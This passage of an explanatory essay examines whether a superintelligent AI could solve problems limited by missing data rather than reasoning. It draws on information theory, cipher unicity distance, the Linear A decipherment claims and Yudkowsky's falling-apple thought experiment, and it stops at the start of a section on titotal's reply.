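# Can a sufficiently intelligent AI solve a problem limited by measurement rather than reasoning?

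## What the dispute is about

A scientific question can stay open because nobody has had the right idea or because nobody has collected the right data. People who think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a very intelligent system could do when the data are missing. Some hold that no amount of intelligence can make up for a missing observation. Others hold that such limits are usually less strict than they appear. Forecasts of how quickly AI could speed up science depend heavily on the answer.

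*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives an example of a question that reasoning alone could settle, without any observation of the world. The question was whether a computer can multiply two four-by-four matrices (square tables of numbers, here complex numbers) with fewer than 49 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody beat it in this setting for 56 years. Then AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, found a method that needs 48.

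DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but only two fit the schedule of the instruments that would test them. Whether either one survives is a physical fact about the material, and finding it out seems to take an instrument. The dispute is over whether a sufficiently intelligent AI could find it out without one.

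Measurement here means any contact with the world that yields data, from a photograph to a clinical trial. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that reasons far better than any human but still obeys the laws of physics.

### How much a measurement is worth

The usual unit of information is the bit, which is the amount gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Suppose a hospital has 1,024 blood samples and its staff know that exactly one carries a virus. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, finding the infected sample takes ten bits.

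Before any test, each sample has a probability of 1 in 1,024 of being the infected one. That is its prior, the probability of a possible answer before the data come in. The hospital now runs a cheap test on sample 300. The test always comes out positive on infected blood, but one time in eight it comes out positive on clean blood too. A positive result is therefore eight times more probable if sample 300 carries the virus than if it does not, and this eight is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

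1 : 1,023 × 8 = 8 : 1,023, or a probability of about 0.8%.

A likelihood ratio of eight doubles the odds three times, so the result is three bits of evidence for sample 300. Three more positives from tests that err independently raise the odds to 4,096:1,023, a probability of about 80%. But if a harmless protein in clean blood sets off the test every time, a second positive is certain after the first, whether or not the virus is present. Its likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the odds don't change.

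Good reasoning can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If exactly one of a hospital's 1,024 samples contains a virus and the test is perfect, checking samples one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. The hospital can instead mix drops from half the samples, test the mixture to learn which half contains the virus, and repeat with that half, finding the infected sample in ten tests. No method using only yes-or-no tests can beat ten on average, because each answer gives at most one bit of information on average. Prior information can reduce the number further. If records show that only 16 of the donors had ever been anywhere the virus circulates, four tests are enough. With no records and no test, even the best possible mind has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right sample, the same as anyone else.

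### The case for the limit

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" in *Thinkism* (2008) for the belief that one only has to think about problems smartly enough to solve them. He was criticizing writers who expected a "Singularity", a point at which self-improving machines would solve technical problems faster than society could follow. In one scenario he quotes, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few more, orders some by e-mail, and two days later has proteins that assemble themselves into a working nanodevice.

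Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He wrote that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works by reading and contemplating all the world's scientific literature, or come up with working fusion in a day by thinking over every past fission experiment. Somebody has to run experiments to get the missing data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. He argued that simulation doesn't avoid this delay, since people still have to check a simulated cell against a real one at the real cell's pace. He did expect AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions no human would ask.

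Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, turned the worry into a framework in 2024 with *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and tries to work out what would still hold them up. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or capital: an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes to speak in the same way of the marginal returns to intelligence, and he guesses at five factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

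- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for the one before.
- The need for data. Sometimes raw data are lacking and more intelligence does not help. His example is particle physics, where theories outnumber the accelerator results that could choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems, chaotic ones above all, defeat prediction beyond a short horizon however good the predictor.
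- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments hold back things that would work technically, and an AI with good aims would not simply override them.
- Physical laws. Nothing outruns light, and erasing a bit costs a minimum of energy.

The need for data is the factor closest to the dispute. The speed of the outside world also matters when a measurement is possible but takes time. Amodei takes a middle position. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that real-world data and social factors limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

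DeBardeleben starts by conceding most of the optimists' case, supposing that machines are better, faster and cheaper than people at almost any scientific task that can be done through a computer. Hypotheses, code and analysis then become plentiful, while the choice of worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, validation, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision become scarce by comparison. He sees this already happening in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems, and reviewing and correcting such results is now the slow part.

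He also raises the objection that choosing and checking are forms of reasoning, so capable agents should make them easy too. He accepts this except where a task needs something that inference cannot supply. "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model," he writes, and some observations cannot be made later if they are missed. Still, he allows that machine reasoning may one day extract far more from the available evidence than it does now.

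How much a scarce input slows the whole depends on its share of the work. Karthik Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, put this into a formula in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), borrowing Amdahl's law from computer architecture. If AI can accelerate a fraction *f* of the work, and does that part *S* times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*).

The total speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*), however large *S* becomes. Duraisamy guesses that AI could take on 90% of what slows pure mathematics, which would allow at most a tenfold speed-up. He guesses only 30% for commercial aviation, where people have to build prototypes, fly them for thousands of hours and convince regulators, so the speed-up there would be at most about 1.4 times. He admits that the formula treats these shares as constant, though a breakthrough might change them.

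The economics writer Noah Smith argues in a 2026 post in his newsletter Noahpinion that even an infinitely advanced model with infinite computing power could not get more information out of data than the data contain. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that performance on some tasks has a provably low limit at any level of intelligence, with chaotic systems as the main example. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who take the bolder view that humans are already close to the limit in forecasting events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error.

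### Four claims against it

Few critics deny that measurements matter. Their replies reduce to four claims, any of which a person can hold without the others. Several appear in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

One claim is that existing data hold more information than anyone has extracted. According to the supplement, a reasoner that thinks more and better can often skip a test because earlier observations already contain the answer. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, illustrates this with face recognition. In one study, half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. Picking one face from a million takes only about 20 bits, so a very crude picture is enough for someone who knows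 the faces and has a good sense of how each would look when blurred. The essay speculates that a mind with equally specialised skills for unfamiliar scientific data might make large discoveries from very little of it. Yudkowsky has made the boldest claim of this sort, about the physics a superintelligence could infer from three frames of a falling apple.

Amodei's example from biology is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes the claim more carefully. He asks how much better than humans an AI could become at using small amounts of sense data to learn which actions serve its goals. He accepts that prediction has limits, but points out that this does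 not mean humans are near them. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree on that point.

Another claim is that the stated limit depends on an assumption that can be dropped. Kelly wrote as if nobody could end death from ageing without learning in detail how cells age. *Think Twice* replies that therapies which repair damage faster than it builds up might be enough, and might require much less knowledge. The hospital's minimum of ten tests also assumed that a test returns only yes or no. If the laboratory has a machine that reports how much virus a mixture contains, and knows how concentrated the virus is in infected blood, it can put a different volume of each sample into one mixture and identify the infected sample from a single, sufficiently precise result.

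Another claim is that an intelligent agent can build better or faster measurements. A laboratory may be unable to speed up Kelly's cells, but it can observe many of them at once. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that runs 1,536 chemical experiments together on 23 nanolitres of each compound. The supplement lists several ways an agent could use reasoning to reduce waiting. It might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many unreliable ones in parallel. It might run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards, much as the hospital did with its mixtures. It might also order a single bacterium with the genes for every drug it wants to try, where a human team would order the drugs one by one. The supplement's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million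 under budget, after improved methods let scientists map most of the genome in the last two years.

The supplement concedes that even very fast reasoners must sometimes wait for a result. It compares them to a shopper whose grocery trip takes three hours, two riding a horse to and from the shop and one inside it. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no car could cut it below an hour. Duraisamy uses the same arithmetic. The disagreement is over whether greater intelligence can also shorten the wait for results, which corresponds to the hour in the shop.

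Amodei leans towards the critics on that question, at least in the long run. He writes that hard constraints in the short run may become more malleable to intelligence over time. For instance, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build an instrument to collect the data they lack. He pictures other factors limiting intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence gradually finding ways around them, though never around physical law. Some readers think he still concedes too much to these limits. One commenter on the copy of his essay at the forum LessWrong asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no way round it, when AI would apply more intellectual labour to it than civilisation has ever spent on any topic.

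The last claim is that an agent can act well without settling the question. The supplement suggests taking one's ten best guesses, working out what to do in each case, and building a device that works whichever guess is true. By its account, the engineers of the GPS satellites did something similar when they programmed in two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Likewise, if the hospital only wants to protect its patients, it can throw away all 1,024 samples without finding out which one carried the virus.

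### Fixed evidence and new evidence

Much of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether an AI could solve the problem using only the data people have already collected. The second is whether it could do so if it were also allowed to choose, speed up or invent measurements. *Think Twice* makes nearly the same distinction. It separates how hard it is for a given agent to reach a given conclusion from given data from whether anyone can accelerate experiments.

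Kelly's essay makes two claims. The first, that nobody could figure out how the human body works by reading the literature, is about fixed evidence. The second, that experiments take calendar time, is about new evidence, and it could be false even if the first is true. A critic who cites a robot that runs 1,536 experiments at once gives a fair reply to the second claim but doesn't address the first. A defender of the limit makes the reverse mistake by answering a proposal for a better instrument with the claim that thought alone produces no data.

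The same thing happens in Amodei's account of sceptical biologists, who usually complain that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve their quality. He replies that they should picture a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people and robots in the laboratory, and invents new measurement techniques. Both could be right, because the biologists are talking about what AI can do with fixed evidence and Amodei is talking about an AI that can gather more. DeBardeleben's sentence about the unmade measurement is true almost by definition if the evidence is fixed. How soon an AI could get that measurement made is a separate question, which he discusses when he writes about laboratories and the queues for their instruments.

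The four claims also divide along this line. The claim that old data hold more than people have found is about fixed evidence, and the claim about better instruments is about new evidence. Dropping an assumption can help in either case. Acting without an answer may need no further data, but it leaves the original question open. With fixed evidence, no reasoner can make progress on a question whose rival answers predict exactly the same data, however much of that data anyone collects, because every likelihood ratio is then one. Statisticians call such a question unidentifiable, and often the only way to make progress on it is to take a different kind of measurement.

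### The nine cases

In each of the nine cases below, someone has proposed that missing measurements were the obstacle. The cases are secret codes, the falling apple, the discovery of relativity, the shapes of proteins, microscopes and scanners, the weather, particle colliders together with the one sky astronomers can observe, new medicines, and AI systems that run their own experiments. The selection favours cases with something definite to check, such as a proof, a measured error or a trial result, and gives each of the four claims at least one case that could support it and one that could count against it. The cases are not a random sample, and famous successes and failures are better documented than ordinary ones, so counting how many of these limits were overcome would not show how often limits are overcome in general. For each case, the main questions are which data were missing, what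 better reasoning did or could do without them, and what only new data could do.

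## Codes and ciphers: when no amount of thought can recover the message

People can often calculate whether breaking a cipher is limited by reasoning or by information. A cipher makes a message unreadable using a key, a secret setting that the sender and receiver share. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out what an enemy could learn from an intercepted message if they knew the enciphering method and had unlimited time and labour, but lacked the key. That enemy is a good stand-in for a superintelligence that has to work with fixed evidence.

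### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a random key, as long as the message, that the sender uses only once. Suppose a commander wants to send the order HOLD. The commander numbers the letters from 0 for A to 25 for Z and adds a key letter to each letter of the message, starting again from 0 after 25. With the key XMCK, HOLD becomes EANN. H is 7 and X is 23, which add up to 30, and this wraps round to 4, the number for E.

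An enemy who intercepts EANN and tries the key XMCK will read HOLD. But the key ZPJJ turns the same four letters into FLEE, and every other four-letter string also has a key that produces it. Trying every key gives the enemy a list of all possible four-letter strings, with no way to tell which is right.

There are 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 keys, all equally probable. For each possible message, exactly one key encrypts it as EANN. The probability of intercepting EANN is therefore 1 in 456,976 whatever the commander wrote, so the likelihood ratio between any two messages is one. If the enemy thought HOLD three times as probable as FLEE before the interception, the enemy should still think so afterwards.

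Shannon called this property perfect secrecy. He proved that a cipher has it if and only if every message is equally likely to produce any given enciphered text, and that such a cipher needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. This is why the pad has to be so long.

The proof assumes nothing about the enemy's intelligence, so the result holds for a superintelligence too. It does depend on the pad being random, secret and used only once. Shannon noted that if the sender instead uses a passage from a book as the key, codebreakers can usually recover a unique solution, because both the key and the message then follow the patterns of ordinary language. An enemy can also steal the pad, or watch whether the commander's troops stay where they are. Both are new measurements, which perfect secrecy doesn't rule out.

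### How many letters settle a message

Most ciphers have keys much shorter than the messages they protect. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter with another and uses the same replacements throughout. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, gives the example of the enciphered text XYZ, which could stand for CAT or DOG. The cipher preserves only the pattern of repeated letters, and many words consist of three different letters. A longer text has a more distinctive pattern. The unicity distance is the length at which only one sensible reading is likely to remain.

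Its formula comes from counting. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, each letter would carry log2(26), or about 4.7 bits. English carries only about 1.5 bits a letter, because a reader can partly predict what comes next (a *q*, for example, is almost always followed by a *u*). The difference, about 3.2 bits, is the redundancy of the language. Of the 2^(4.7*N*) possible strings of *N* letters, roughly 2^(1.5*N*) are sensible English, so a random string makes sense with a probability of about 2^(−3.2*N*).

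Now let the enemy decipher the text with every key in turn. A wrong key produces something close to a random string. If picking out the right key takes *H* bits (the key entropy), there are 2^*H* keys, and the expected number of wrong ones that give sensible English is about

2^*H* × 2^(−3.2*N*) = 2^(*H* − 3.2*N*).

This falls to one when 3.2*N* equals *H*, so

unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter.

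A simple substitution cipher has 26! (26 × 25 × … × 1) keys, about 4 × 10^26. Its key entropy is log2(26!), or about 88 bits. Dividing that by English's redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter gives about 28 letters, the approximate length needed to determine the key. With 20 letters, about 20 million wrong keys are still expected to yield sensible text, while with 40 letters the expected number is about one trillionth.

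The figure is rough. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) takes English to be slightly more redundant and gets 25. Shannon assumed less redundancy, about 2.3 bits a letter, which would give about 38. But he also took into account that a short message uses only part of the alphabet, so part of the key has no effect on it. In Lin's example, ATTACKATDAWN contains seven different letters, and only about 32 of the key's 88 bits affect its ciphertext. With that correction Shannon got about 27. He reported that tests put the true value between 20 and 30. Cryptograms of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while those of 20 usually had several that were easy to find.

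Lin found a lower number than Shannon. He took passages from six novels, treated them as the only possible messages, and checked how often an enciphered passage matched just one of them. At 18 letters, more than 99% did. His number is lower partly because his codebreaker starts with a narrower prior, knowing that the passage comes from one of the six novels, while Shannon's has to consider anything that could be English. The hospital with travel records could rule out most of its donors in a similar way.

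The unicity distance also gives a test for claimed solutions. Shannon observed that clever analysts had often "read a solution" into an obscure text through some complicated process. He advised trusting a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance and being highly suspicious of it otherwise. The Zodiac Killer, a murderer who wrote to Californian newspapers, sent a 340-character cipher in 1969 that nobody solved until 2020. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) quotes von zur Gathen's estimate that its unicity distance is at most 152 characters. The cipher is more than twice that long, so by Shannon's rule the solution is probably right, and the published text had contained enough information to recover the message for half a century before anyone did.

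### When the answer is there but out of reach

Modern ciphers commonly use a key of 128 random bits. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so about 40 letters of enciphered English (128 / 3.2) are enough in principle to determine the message. Nobody knows a practical way to compute it. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about five trillion years to try half.

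A large number of keys does not by itself make a cipher strong. Shannon calculated that a machine trying one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to solve a simple substitution cipher, yet people solve them in newspapers for fun. They can because they don't have to guess the whole key at once. If the most common symbol probably stands for E, a solver can assume it does and see whether the rest looks like English. Shannon estimated that counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter cryptogram cuts the number of plausible keys from about 10^26 to about 10^14. If every test could split the remaining keys in half, 88 tests would find the right one, just as ten tests found the infected sample among 1,024.

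Designers of modern ciphers try to ensure that a key with one wrong bit gives text as meaningless as a key that is wrong throughout. Shannon proposed the principles behind this, which he called confusion and diffusion. But nobody has proved that the ciphers now in use have no shortcut, meaning a way to break them faster than trying every key. Shannon warned that designers had often built systems to resist every known attack, only for codebreakers to invent new ones. A superintelligence might do the same to a 128-bit cipher, but it could not do so to the one-time pad, which has no shortcut to find.

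When the evidence is fixed, the data may not contain the answer, may contain it in a form that no feasible computation can extract, or may contain it in a form that available computers can extract. The information limit is the least data from which unlimited computing could recover the answer, and the computational limit is the least data from which a feasible computation could.

The planted clique problem shows how far apart the information limit and the limit of known efficient methods can be. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other. Someone then secretly picks a group and makes all its members know one another. The task is to find this group, called a clique, from a list of who knows whom. Chance alone should produce about a dozen cliques of 21 people, and almost never one of 22. The usual formula for the information limit, twice log2 of the number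 of people, gives about 27. A planted clique of 27 is almost certain to be the only one of its size, but there are about 10^80 groups of 27 to check. Known efficient methods look for statistical traces of the clique across the whole network, and they need it to have about 100 members, the square root of 10,000.

An "efficient" method here is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A slower program could build up small cliques and test whether each one can grow. With enough computing it could probably find a clique of 27 among 10,000 people, but its running time rises much more steeply as the network grows. Among a million people, the information limit is a clique of about 40, while efficient methods need one of about 1,000. The slower search for a clique of 40 would take far too long on any existing computer. Many computer scientists suspect that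 no efficient method can close this gap, but they have not proved it.

Between the two limits, extra data can replace extra thought. Shannon described how, for ciphers, finding the answer takes a great deal of work when there is barely enough text to determine it, and the work falls rapidly as the amount of text grows. So a better reasoner can often solve the problem with less data than a worse one, but never with less than the information limit. Where people have much more data than that limit requires, it is plausible that the data hold more than anyone has extracted.

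### What processing cannot add

The data processing inequality is a general rule in information theory. If someone computes a result from data and has no other contact with the thing the data describe, the result carries no more information about that thing than the data did. Noah Smith's remark about the infinitely advanced model is an informal version of this rule.

The rule is true, but it restricts an AI less than people sometimes suppose. It does not depend on how much computing a problem takes. Forty letters encrypted under a 128-bit key already contain the message in the rule's sense, although nobody can read them, so a machine that cracked the cipher would not violate the rule. The rule also applies to everything the reasoner has learned, not only to the file it is working on. A codebreaker who solves a 30-letter cryptogram uses a lifetime's knowledge of English as well as the 30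 letters. An AI that has read most of the world's scientific literature likewise brings a lot of other data to any small dataset. The rule does exclude learning something that neither the dataset nor this background knowledge bears on.

Many questions about cause and effect are unidentifiable, meaning that more data of the same kind cannot settle them. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 500 walk every day. Of the walkers, 100 have back pain, and of the others, 300 do. Walking may prevent back pain, lowering the risk from 60% to 20%. Or walking may have no effect on the back, and pain may keep people at home. The survey would give the same results if 40% of people had back pain for other reasons, a quarter of them walked anyway, and two thirds of the people without pain walked.

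Both explanations predict the same four numbers:

| | Back pain | No back pain |
|---|---|---|
| Walks daily | 100 | 400 |
| Does not walk | 300 | 200 |

A survey of a million people would have the same proportions, and every likelihood ratio between the two explanations would still be one. An AI would have to rely on its prior, perhaps drawn from what it knows about muscles and joints. That prior might be quite good, but the survey would not improve it.

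An experiment can settle the question with far fewer people. Researchers pick half of a group at random and ask that half to walk every day and the other half not to. If walking prevents pain, about 20% of the walkers and 60% of the others should develop it. If walking has no effect, about 40% of each half should. Each participant then yields about an eighth of a bit on average, so 80 people give roughly ten bits, enough to favour the true explanation by a factor of about a thousand. A million survey answers give no bits on this question. Choosing what to measure takes reasoning, so an AI that could run the experiment would have a large advantage over one that could only analyse the survey.

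### Linear A

Linear A is a script that the Minoans of Crete used from about 1800 to 1450 BC, and nobody has convincingly read it. Most of its signs stand for syllables, and some stand for whole words. When Mycenaean Greeks conquered Crete, they adapted the script to write their own language, and archaeologists call that version Linear B. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, building on work by Alice Kober, and showed that its language was Greek. The two scripts share about 60 syllable signs, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), so scholars can guess how much of Linear A sounded, but they don't know what the words mean.

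Aletihad's *هل يستطيع الذكاء الاصطناعي فك رموز اللغات القديمة؟*, an Arabic newspaper article on AI and ancient languages, counts no more than about 7,500 signs in the surviving texts. That looks like plenty compared with the 28 letters needed to solve a substitution cipher. AI Clambake's figures imply about 73 syllable signs, and a key matching them to 73 known syllables would have an entropy of about 350 bits. If each sign had even one bit of redundancy, 350 signs would be enough to determine the key.

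But that calculation assumes that the reader knows the language and can recognise its redundancy. The vocabulary and grammar of Linear A are also unknown, so they are in effect part of the key. Shannon saw that his method would fail in such cases, and gave the example of a message intercepted between Martian invaders, where the prior probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything. The Linear A texts are also a poor sample of the language, since many are inventories of goods.

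Elizabeth Barber's 1974 book on archaeological decipherment gave a mathematical method for working out how much text a provable decipherment needs. In a comment that forms the body of Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she wrote that by this method there is still too little Linear A if the language is unrelated to any known one, and only just about enough if scholars have some knowledge of a related language. With less text than the method requires, "one can neither prove NOR DISPROVE any purported decipherment." She added that a language from the Semitic family, which includes Hebrew and Arabic, would be a hard case even though scholars know the family well. Semitic languages put different parts of a word's meaning into its consonants and its vowels, while each Linear A sign stands for a consonant and a vowel together.

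The best-known recent attempt with AI proposes such a language. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, claimed that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language that was a precursor of biblical Hebrew. AI Clambake, whose author says he knows Di Mino socially, describes how Di Mino reached this conclusion. He was studying a set of prayer inscriptions that follow one formula. The opening word appears in varying forms at five sanctuaries and contains sign 301, which Linear B lacks. Reading that sign as *na* gave him the Semitic root *n-w-y*, "to dwell". He then derived sound values for 40 signs, 13 of which had no accepted value, and translated 408 words. Scholars at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim at the time, and in July Mint's *Cracking the code* still described it as under review.

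The AI had a limited part in this. Di Mino used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write scripts that searched and cross-referenced the digitised inscriptions. Mint reports that the idea was his and that the scripts saved months of checking by hand. According to Stuff, a South African site, he relied on his own knowledge to compare the language with others. Cyrus Gordon had already argued for the Semitic theory in 1957, without convincing the field.

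It is hard to say how much weight the reading deserves, and the theory of ciphers suggests why. In the prayer word, the *w* and the *y* come from signs with accepted values, but the decipherer was free to choose the value of sign 301. The scripts distinguish about a dozen consonants, which gives about a dozen chances to find a real root in one of several Semitic languages, so finding one that suits a shrine is not very surprising. The word list allows far more freedom. If the decipherer could choose among eight plausible translations for each of the 408 words, those choices alone would amount to 1,224 bits, about fourteen times the key entropy of a substitution cipher. Aletihad makes the same point less formally, arguing that almost any hypothesis will produce some chance matches in so small a corpus. Fast computer scripts don't remove this problem, and they can make it worse if they let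 a researcher try thousands of readings and keep the ones that fit. Di Mino also says that his readings clear up some difficulties in Linear B. That would be better evidence if specialists agreed, because the Linear B texts played no part in his starting guess.

AI has done better where scholars already know the language family. Mint gives the example of Ugaritic, a Semitic language from the coast of Syria, where models could carry over patterns from its known relatives. It also mentions that AI can fill gaps in damaged inscriptions by predicting the missing signs. But if a program has learned only from the surviving Linear A inscriptions, its guesses at the missing signs can add no information about the Minoan language, by the data processing inequality.

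Oliver Woods and Jemelka, who use Claude Code, ChatGPT and Codex to search, collate and raise objections, make the more modest claim that the language of the same texts is still unresolved but that some of the structure of the accounts can now be tested. A word that regularly stands beside a number equal to the sum of the entries above it probably means something like "total", whatever language the scribe spoke, and anyone can check the addition. The prayers can't be checked this way, and understanding them will probably require more inscriptions or a Linear A text that also survives in a known language.

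## Inferring gravity from three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made his claim about the falling apple in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). He imagines an Earth where the average person would score 140 on today's IQ scale and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars start changing brightness, one star each second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people record the changes as a string of ones and zeros.

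The string nearly repeats every 32 bits, and also every 16,384 bits. Researchers therefore arrange it as a grid with 32 bits in each cell and 512 cells in each row. The stars stop after a month and a half, having sent 256 rows. The frame contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, about as much as a small photograph. The next frame arrives ten years later, and physicists and codebreakers spend those years studying the first one.

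By then two theories are left: the grid is either a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. The researchers distrust any theory tuned to the whole frame, so they occasionally show only the first 32 rows to gifted students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

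The first 128 bits of the second frame rule out the automaton. The objects have moved slightly, so physicists look for laws of motion. The third frame shows how the movement is changing and forces a major revision, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. The reader eventually learns that humanity is a simulation on the aliens' computer, standing for an AI whose makers have underestimated it.

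Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayes' rule and watched the world through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, explains gravity by the curvature of space and time, while Newton's theory explains it by a force between masses. Yudkowsky adds that relativity might not be the leading hypothesis at that point, only one "under direct consideration", and that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

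### How much one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. As he states it, one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose every hypothesis still in play predicts the next bit with certainty, and those that predict a 1 have a total probability of *p*. A 1 eliminates the others, which have a probability of 1 − *p*, and a 0 eliminates the ones with probability *p*. The average share eliminated is therefore

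*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than one half. A surprising bit can do much more. If *p* is 1 in 1,024 and a 1 arrives, it removes all but about a thousandth of the probability. But such a 1 seldom arrives, and the average for that bit is only about 0.2%.

Even so, the limit is very high. If each bit halved the possibilities, half a megabyte could pick out one hypothesis even if the number of hypotheses were more than a million digits long. Real frames hold far fewer useful bits because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear a quantity is bounded, they assume the bound is of a familiar size. He points out that the power of a supernova is bounded too, but a flameproof suit would not protect anyone from one. His imaginary civilisation, with ten years for each frame, still falls far short of the limit, and he would bet, though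 not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to it.

The story can't show how quickly real scientists would work out unknown laws of physics, because Yudkowsky decided what his characters found. But the arithmetic of the limit doesn't depend on the story.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures people against an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that gives a probability for every next bit of the data. A program *n* bits long gets a prior of 2^(−*n*), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. If several programs express the same law, the shortest one gets the most weight. The method applies Bayes' rule to all the programs and predicts by averaging their predictions, weighted by their updated probabilities.

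Suppose the world follows a program *K* bits long. That program is one of those in the average and starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*), so the method gives any run of data at least 2^(−*K*) times the probability that the true program gives it. Statisticians measure surprise in bits, so that an event with a probability of one in eight carries three bits of surprise. The method's total surprise therefore never exceeds the true program's by more than *K* bits, no matter how much data there is. A related result limits the errors in the probabilities. If one squares the gap between the method's probability and the true one at every step and adds up the squares, the expected total is at most about 0.35*K*.

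If the world is deterministic and its program takes 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), the method is guaranteed to assign less than 50% probability to the correct next bit fewer than 8,000 times in total. But the guarantee is about predictions, and it doesn't determine when the errors happen. A reasoner that had watched only apples might predict them perfectly with the wrong law, then make its mistakes years later when given a telescope.

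Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no computer can examine every program. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and can differ between two languages by up to the length of a translator between them. With little data, the choice of language can decide which law ranks first. One commenter on the story objected that the scheme assumes a universe whose laws a computer could follow. Another answered that ours seems to have such laws, at least to the precision science currently needs.

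The priors have a simple consequence for the apple. If one law takes *L* more bits to write than another, it starts 2^*L* times less probable:

odds for the longer law = 2^(−*L*) × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that relativity takes 100 more bits to describe than Newton's theory, making it about 10^30 times less probable before any data. If independent observations were each eight times more probable under relativity than under Newton's theory, each one would reduce the gap by three bits, and relativity would become the more probable theory after 34 of them. But if both theories predict the data equally well, a billion more frames would not change the gap.

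### What the three frames show

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple is at rest in the first. The apple falls about 5 mm before the second frame and another 16 mm before the third. The difference between the two steps, 11 mm, gives its acceleration. Three positions always fit some constant acceleration, so the AI would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration stays the same. The AI also has no ruler or clock, so it can measure the acceleration only in pixels and frames. If the picture shows a metre of height in 1,000 rows, each pixel covers a millimetre, and the AI learns that something red speeds up by 11 pixels per frame per frame.

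The physics that might tell it more has much smaller effects:

| Effect over the three frames | Change in the apple's position | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The fall itself | 22 mm | 22 |
| Air resistance | about 0.001 mm | about 1/1,000 |
| Gravity strengthening as the apple gets closer to the Earth's centre | about 0.025 nm | about 1/40 million |
| The difference between relativity and Newton's theory | about 0.015 nm | about 1/65 million |
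| The pull of a second apple half a metre away | about 0.00006 nm | about 1/17 billion |

At the Earth's surface, relativity changes the acceleration of a slowly moving object by a little under one part in a billion. Over a 2 cm fall, the difference is a fraction of the width of an atom. Software can often locate an edge to within less than a pixel by averaging over many pixels, but even a precision of a hundredth of a pixel would be several hundred thousand times too coarse. A perfect camera wouldn't help much, because an AI that doesn't know the Earth's mass couldn't distinguish an acceleration a billionth larger from the pull of a very slightly heavier planet. The likelihood ratio between Newtonian gravity and relativity is therefore practically one.

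### titotal's reply

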